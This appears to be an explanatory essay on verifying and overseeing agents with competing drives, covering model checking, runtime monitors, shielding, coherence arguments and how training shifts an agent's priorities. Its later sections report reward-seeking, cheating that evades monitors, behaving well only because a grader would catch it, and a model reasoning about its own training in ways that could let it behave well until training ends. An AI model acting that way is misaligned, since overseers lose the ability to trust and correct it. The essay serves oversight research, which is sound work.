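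A robot can also pass every check with priorities its overseers would reject. In the Care-O-bot's list, the fridge warning has a priority of 60 and the reminder to take medicine at 5 p.m. has 50. The reminder is interruptible, so an open fridge door can cut it off, and none of the seven properties concerns medicine.

Model checkers can also help produce a controller instead of checking an existing one. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes robots in offices and care homes whose software repeatedly uses this method to choose what to do as their map of the building changes. The method can balance competing objectives, such as saving battery power, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters.

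### Behaviour trees

Many robots use behaviour trees, which resemble Bryson's ranked plans. At regular intervals, called ticks, the controller starts again from the top of the tree. Some nodes run their branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, and others run theirs in order until one fails or is still running. The nodes at the ends of the branches check conditions or perform actions.

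Serbinowska and colleagues built a tool that translates these trees into models for a model checker. The tool treats each tick as a single step, however many nodes the controller visits. On an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked one kind of property in about 2 seconds and another in about 154. When they made the tool model each node visit separately, it exceeded its five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

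The number of nodes can give the wrong impression of how hard a check is. The tree with 2,055 nodes has only about 6,000 reachable states. A drone controller with a little over 30 nodes has about 7.5 million, because it also tracks position, height and other variables. Checking that the drone's height stayed within bounds took 87 seconds.

Serbinowska and colleagues based the drone controller on an example in Ingrand's *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025), which they could not reproduce exactly because their tool handles some nodes differently. They checked whether their version always activates landing when the battery is critical, which the original specification had not required, and found that it does not. The tree remembers which branch was running and returns to it at the next tick. If the drone is already navigating in response to a low battery when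 the battery becomes critical, this memory can keep the more urgent drive from taking control, because the tree skips the check that would make the drone land.

The tool can also check trees that contain small neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. One network matched all its training data and the other matched 99.95 per cent of it. The input was the drone's position and its goal. This gives 10,000 combinations, so the tool ran each network on all of them and stored the outputs in a table.

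The checker proved that neither network would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. For the network with perfect accuracy, it also proved that the drone would always reach a goal that was free of obstacles. It couldn't prove this for the other network, which had an error rate of one in 2,000 and could repeat an action that made no progress, leaving the drone stuck.

These results are exact because the table contains every possible input. The method would not work for a network that takes images as input, because even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

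### Checking the final action

Engineers can check what the agent is about to do instead of modelling its drives. In Lui Sha's Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller is the backup. A monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. The proof has to cover the monitor, the backup and the surroundings, but not the main controller, which could be anything, including a neural network.

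Suppose the delivery robot's backup can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks the robot ten times a second. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second and must slow to 0.3 metres per second before it comes within a metre of a person. Slowing takes 0.91 metres, and the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to act when the person is about 2 metres away.

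That assumes the person stands still. If they walk towards the robot at 1 metre per second, they cover another 1.5 metres while it slows, so the monitor has to act at about 3.5 metres. If a resident steps out of a doorway a metre ahead, the robot breaks the limit whatever the monitor does. To guarantee the limit, the engineers would have to make the robot slow down before every doorway someone could step out of.

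Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks those whose risk is too high. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. With risk thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training, so someone who looked only at its reward could have missed the danger.

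Small risks can add up over many actions. If a robot takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent. An overseer should therefore ask whether a risk limit applies to each action or to a whole day.

Shields also need information about the agent's environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods assume engineers know how actions affect safety, which they seldom do. Its method estimates these effects from samples and prepares for the worst case consistent with the estimates. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

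*RECREG* (2026) shows how the guarantee depends on what the designers know. If they fully know the environment's dynamics, its shield guarantees safety from the start of training. Another version needs no model of the dynamics, but its proof covers only what the shield's estimates converge to, so it offers little assurance early in training.

The size of the system is another obstacle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that one family of methods with strong guarantees scales exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. If each variable has 100 possible values, three variables give a million combinations and six give a trillion.

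A shield can leave an agent with competing drives stuck on one drive while its other needs go unmet. Suppose the delivery drive has control and the robot tries to pass a resident, but the shield blocks the move. The delivery deficit keeps growing, so the drive stays in control and the robot tries again. The robot never endangers the resident, but its battery may run flat while it waits. The engineers can reduce this risk by having each blocked action weaken the cue for the drive that produced it, so that another drive can take over. They would then need to verify the arbiter and shield together.

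### Decisions with a deadline

Some guarantees are impossible even with a perfect model. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no mechanism can always choose between separate options within a fixed time if its input varies continuously.

Lamport's argument uses Buridan's ass. One bale of hay is at position 0 and another is at position 1, and the ass starts at a position *x* from 0 to 1. *A*ₜ(*x*) is its position after time *t*. If it starts at a bale, it stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the laws of motion are continuous, so for any fixed *t*, the later position varies continuously with the starting position. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *A*ₜ(*x*) must therefore take every value in between. So for any *t*, including one long enough for the ass to starve, some starting positions leave it between the bales.

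Giving the ass a special rule to follow when it can't decide, as people often suggest, doesn't solve the problem. The ass would then have to decide whether it is undecided, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random vibrations don't solve the problem either, because they can push an ass into indecision as easily as out of it.

Lamport's more practical example is a driver who must either cross a railway before a train arrives or wait until it has passed. A driver who reaches the crossing early enough will be on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives late will be on the near side. If the car's position when the train comes varies continuously with the driver's arrival time, some arrival times leave the car on the track. The delivery robot has the same problem if the fire door closes at a fixed time.

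Computer engineers had to deal with this problem in circuits they also call arbiters, which decide, for example, whether a signal from another device has arrived. Such a circuit can produce a voltage halfway between the values for 0 and 1. With good design, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If the chance halves every nanosecond, it is less than one in a trillion after 40 nanoseconds.

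The principle is therefore compatible with reliable robots. Once the delivery robot has stored the strengths 0.40 and 0.36 as digits, it can compare them in a fixed time. The difficulty arises before that, when a circuit turns a continuous signal into digits, and afterward, when the robot has to move before a deadline. Engineers can make the risk in the circuit negligible, and they may be able to remove the deadline for the movement. Lamport describes a car approaching a tree that it could pass on either side. If the driver slows down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, the car can always stop in time and will never hit it, but it might take arbitrarily long to get past.

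### Motives and learned systems

A proof that a delivery robot obeys a speed limit applies equally to two robots that obey it for different reasons. One slows down because its keep-clear drive takes control. The other has a drive that pushes it towards residents, and the monitor stops it every time.

The monitor's log could help tell the two robots apart. If the monitor intervenes twice a week on one and 400 times a day on the other, the engineers should look for a faulty drive in the second. But a low number of interventions is weak evidence of a good motive, because an agent that trains with a monitor may just learn where the limit is.

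Training with a shield can also leave an agent less prepared to act safely without it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that has to avoid an adversary, and lists as a benefit that the shielded agent doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. This makes training safer and faster. But the agent may have no tendency of its own to avoid the adversary, so removing the shield could be dangerous even if the agent had a perfect safety record with it.

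Limits on single actions also do not prevent harm from a series of permitted actions. The delivery robot could take every medicine to the wrong room without exceeding 0.3 metres per second.

Engineers can't list every input to a language-model agent the way Serbinowska and colleagues did for their small networks. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 items. The agent's surroundings are just as hard to model, since they may include anyone it writes to and any website it visits.

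Engineers can guarantee some limits on what an agent with competing drives does. For example, they can write payment software that rejects any transfer above £100, whatever the model requests, and verify that software without understanding the model. They can't enforce "never mislead the user" in the same way, because no variable in the software records whether a sentence is misleading. Even the payment limit may not achieve its purpose, since an agent that can't send £150 may be able to send £75 twice.

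## Whether the balance of drives lasts

A proof about the delivery robot covers only the robot as it was when the engineers checked it. If the robot keeps learning, or can reflect on its own conflicts and change how it settles them, the balance between its drives may shift. The drives could merge into one objective, one could come to dominate, or they could stay separate. Philosophers and AI researchers have mostly argued about what a reflective agent has reason to do, while the recent experiments concern how training changes an agent, whether or not it reflects.

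### The case for merging

According to the coherence argument, an agent with conflicting drives can end up worse off by its own standards, so it has reason to resolve the conflict. In the version of the delivery robot whose drives can only rank the available actions, deciding by majority vote makes the robot prefer the charger to waiting, the corridor to the charger, and waiting to the corridor. Suppose the robot is waiting and each change of plan uses 1 per cent of its battery. It switches to the charger, then to the corridor, then back to waiting, now with 3 per cent less charge.

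Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent will pay a small price to swap an option for one it prefers.
2. Because its drives conflict, some series of these swaps would leave it worse off.
3. Someone, or chance, offers it those swaps in that order.
4. The agent judges each swap separately, without looking ahead or back.
5. It ends up worse off by its own standards, since none of its drives favours wasting charge.
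6. If it can change itself, it has reason to remove the flaw.
7. Only an agent with a single, complete ranking of outcomes is free of such flaws.

The robot is unlikely to encounter exactly the wrong swaps in an empty corridor, though a person trying to exploit it might offer them. An agent that looks ahead can also refuse the first swap. But most of the dispute is about completeness, the requirement that any two options be comparable. If an agent values two options equally, any small improvement to one will make it prefer that one, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences may still be unable to rank them.

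### Drives with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent can avoid such losses without a complete ranking. He imagined a committee whose members each have consistent preferences and a veto. If the delivery robot worked this way, it would change plans only when at least one drive gained and none lost. It could never return to a plan it had abandoned, because at least one drive would have to lose what it had gained.

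With the rankings above, at least one drive blocks each change of plan, so the robot keeps whichever plan it started with. Two identical robots in the same corridor could therefore behave differently permanently. *Selection processes for subagents*, which discusses Wentworth's post, gives the example of a financial market. Nobody can drain money from a competitive market through a series of trades, but where the market settles depends on who owned what at the start, so a single utility function over outcomes generally cannot explain its behaviour.

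Few agents with drives work like a committee that must agree unanimously. A frightened animal flees even if that means leaving food behind, and a robot that needed unanimity among its drives would often be unable to act. The committee shows that an agent can avoid losses without a single ranking, but it is a poor model of most arbiters.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more general objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, takes completeness as an axiom, so it cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

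An agent with incomplete preferences can still end up with an option worse than one it gave up. Suppose the robot has a two-hour charging slot and cannot rank it against a delivery, so it swaps. It cannot rank the delivery against a one-hour slot either, so it swaps again and ends up with an hour less charging time. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this rule, the robot remembers the two-hour slot and refuses the one-hour slot. The rule prevents the loss, but it makes the robot's choices depend on its history.

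### Agreements between drives

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued against Wentworth's earlier committee model, pointing out that members with vetoes miss bargains that would benefit all of them.

Suppose the robot has only a charge drive and a delivery drive, each with a veto. On some mornings an urgent load arrives while the robot is charging. If it switched, the delivery drive would gain 10 and the charge drive would lose 3. On other mornings a charger becomes free while the robot is delivering, and the gain and loss are reversed. Each time, the drive that would lose vetoes the switch. But if both kinds of morning are equally likely, an agreement the night before to switch in either case gives each drive an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

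Drives that made every such agreement would end up with something close to a unified objective. If they can also agree to choose between plans by lottery, any plan that cannot be improved for one drive without harming another maximises some weighted sum of the drives' values. Harsanyi's theorem also yields a weighted sum, but here bargaining sets the weights.

The agreement needs something to enforce it. By morning it leaves one drive worse off, and that drive then favors breaking it. The delivery robot's simple drives, such as one based on a battery reading, cannot commit the robot to later actions, so the argument hardly applies to them. It applies better to an agent with a planner that can consider all its drives and constrain its later choices. Even then, Pitis's result means that no fixed weights will keep the agent consistent if its drives discount the future at different rates.

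### Coalitions and bargaining

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a view between these two, which he calls coalitional agency. He treats an agent as a coalition of subagents with their own goals, held together by a decision procedure that gives each a reason to cooperate. A plain weighted sum is a weak basis for a coalition because a member can gain influence by exaggerating its preferences. The simulated rabbit had this problem when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied its wolf module's rewards by ten.

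One rule from bargaining theory is immune to this kind of exaggeration. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without an agreement. Suppose the charge and delivery drives are dividing 12 hours, each values every hour equally, and neither gets anything without an agreement. If delivery gets *t* hours, the product is *t*(12 − *t*), which is largest at 6 hours each. Multiplying the delivery drive's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the split stays the same. With the same exaggeration, maximising the sum of the gains would give delivery all 12 hours.

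But if the delivery drive could secure 4 hours without an agreement, the product would be (*t* − 4)(12 − *t*), and delivery would get 8 hours. The split therefore depends on what each drive could get without a bargain. If further training made the delivery drive better at holding on to control, delivery would get more time even though neither drive's goal had changed. Bargaining between drives is still a theoretical possibility, since an agent can divide its time this way without it.

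### Where separate drives would come from

Engineers wrote the delivery robot's drives by hand. A trained network would have several drives only if something in its training favoured them. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests five ways this could happen, as rough thoughts without experiments:

- **Time pressure.** An animal that may have to fight or flee could prepare both responses in parallel and pick one once it sees how strong the predator is.
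- **Simplicity.** Training may find several small circuits, with something to switch between them, more easily than one large circuit that serves every goal.
- **Changing demands.** If food is always scarce but predators come and go, adding a separate system for hiding may be easier than rebuilding the one for feeding. Damage to one system would also leave the other intact.
- **Predicting others.** An agent that models the people around it might start to use those models in its own decisions.
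- **Internal criticism.** One part of an agent might perform better if another part looked for its mistakes.

The post proposes a test of the time-pressure idea, in which a network receives a crucial fact only at its last layer. If the idea is right, the earlier layers should prepare separate responses for the last layer to choose between. A commenter suggests a simpler source of conflict. A future state of the world is too complicated to consider all at once, so an agent may find it attractive when considering one aspect and unattractive when considering another. This would produce competing preferences without separate modules.

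Dulberg and colleagues' modular agents learned faster than a single learner, which makes the simplicity idea more plausible. But the researchers separated the modules by design, so the result is weak evidence that modules would separate through training alone.

### How training shifts the balance

Researchers who study language models often talk about "cognitive patterns" instead of drives. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term for computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A drive is a cognitive pattern with a deficit that grows and shrinks. Not all patterns have such a deficit, so some findings about patterns may not apply to drives.

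Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen patterns that are already common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies how models lose variety in their strategies during this kind of training, and derives an equation for how the probability of an attempt changes. Leaving out the noise terms, it is

change in probability = learning rate × current probability × advantage

where the advantage reflects how well this attempt and similar ones score. With equal advantages, an approach the model uses 10 per cent of the time gains ten times as much probability as one it uses 1 per cent of the time. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer". An overseer should therefore measure an agent's priorities before reinforcement learning begins, since a small early lead can decide which pattern wins.

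The dominant drive may differ from one context to another. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations in that context, and the effect spreads to similar contexts. The delivery robot could thus learn to put people first in doorways and deliveries first in empty corridors. It would still have several drives, though one would dominate in each place.

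Selection can also preserve a mixture of drives. *Alignment by Socialization* models a population of copies of one agent, each choosing between completing a task and following a rule. In each generation, all the copies face the same circumstances, which reward only one of the two actions. Suppose they reward completing the task in 70 per cent of generations, and each rewarded copy leaves three copies while the others leave none.

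| Share of copies taking the task action | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 times |
| 70% | 1.63 times |
| 90% | 1.40 times |
| 100% | Dies out |

When all copies face the same circumstances, the best share of task actions matches how often those circumstances reward the task. A population that always takes the task action disappears the first time circumstances reward the rule. But if each copy faced separate circumstances, that population would grow fastest, multiplying by 2.1 each generation. Ordinary reinforcement learning is probably closer to this second case, because it averages rewards over many separate attempts, so developers cannot count on it to preserve a balance of drives.

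### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varied training may not keep an agent's drives diverse, even if each context favours its own pattern. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

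*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, explores the same idea with a toy model in which an AI can score well by learning skills specific to each environment or by reasoning about how the grader will score it. Suppose developers can run 1,000 practice attempts. A specific skill improves only through practice in its own environment, while reasoning about the grader also gets a tenth of the benefit from practice in other environments.

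| Environments | Effective practice per environment, specific skill | Effective practice per environment, reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if there were enough environments. This result assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average, and that this skill carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. The model also doesn't penalize reward-seeking for the effort spent reasoning about a grader, which could go into the task instead.

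Another commenter's objection is more important for an agent with drives. A variety of environments should favour any widely useful pattern, including ones unrelated to seeking reward, such as arithmetic. It could also favour a general motive to do what the developers intended. The model gives no reason to expect variety to favour reward-seeking over that motive unless the grader sometimes rewards something other than what they intended.

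The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training, not training runs with different amounts of variety, so neither tests the prediction directly.

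Reward-seeking could also dominate without changing what an agent does in tests. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. A delivery robot that refrained for the same reason could appear to have balanced drives, but the balance would depend on a grader being likely to catch it.

### Agents that consider their own training

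An agent might also influence how training changes it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that this language model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took that into account when deciding what to do. They noticed this in transcripts of standard behavioural tests that did not mention training or future models, and they had not tried to provoke it.

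The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

These transcripts are evidence that a model can think about its future training, but they do not show that it succeeded in changing a later model or that it had competing drives. If an agent with competing drives did reason this way, the drive in control during training would have an advantage in staying dominant. For example, a delivery robot dominated by its delivery drive might hide its priorities by acting cautiously during training. The engineers would then see no need to strengthen its keep-clear drive, and its priorities would last.

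An overseer should therefore compare how the agent behaves when it appears to be in training with how it behaves when it appears to be at work. Højmark and Newman also recommend studying models throughout training, since the final version may no longer show how its priorities formed.

### What to recheck and what to keep fixed

Engineers can keep parts of an agent fixed while the rest learns, but a fixed part may still depend on parts that change.

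| Kept fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|
| Speed limit enforced by a separate monitor | How often the monitor has to intervene, and the accuracy of its sensors |
| Arbiter's code | The scale of the drive strengths it compares |
| Set points | What the readings mean |
| One drive's network | The inputs it receives, and the strength of its rivals |

Suppose the engineers verify the arbiter that multiplies deficits by cues and then retrain only the camera system. A person at a given distance used to produce a proximity cue of 0.9 and now produces one of 0.6. When there is nothing to deliver, the keep-clear drive used to beat the charge drive 0.36 to 0.30. It now loses 0.24 to 0.30, although nobody has changed the arbiter or either drive. The proof about the arbiter's code is still valid, but the readings may no longer satisfy its assumptions.

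After any retraining, engineers should first check that the drives are still on the same scale, then find the points where control passes from one drive to another. They should repeat the tests with different histories, in case the agent has learned to persist longer, and compare each drive's readings with outside measures again. For a language model, they should repeat the same conflicts in the same words so that a change in the results reflects a change in the model.

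Developers may also be able to control where a network stores what it learns. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied models that cheat during training. If developers penalise the cheating that a monitor detects, a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined the learning from detected cheating to a designated set of parameters, which they removed after training. This could prevent even cheating that the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on cheating, with small models and simple monitors, so it is unknown whether it could protect a chosen balance between drives.

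A simpler option is for the delivery robot's engineers to switch off learning once they have verified the robot. Its balance of drives would then change only through wear on the sensors and battery, but the robot could not learn to cope if the care home opened a new wing.
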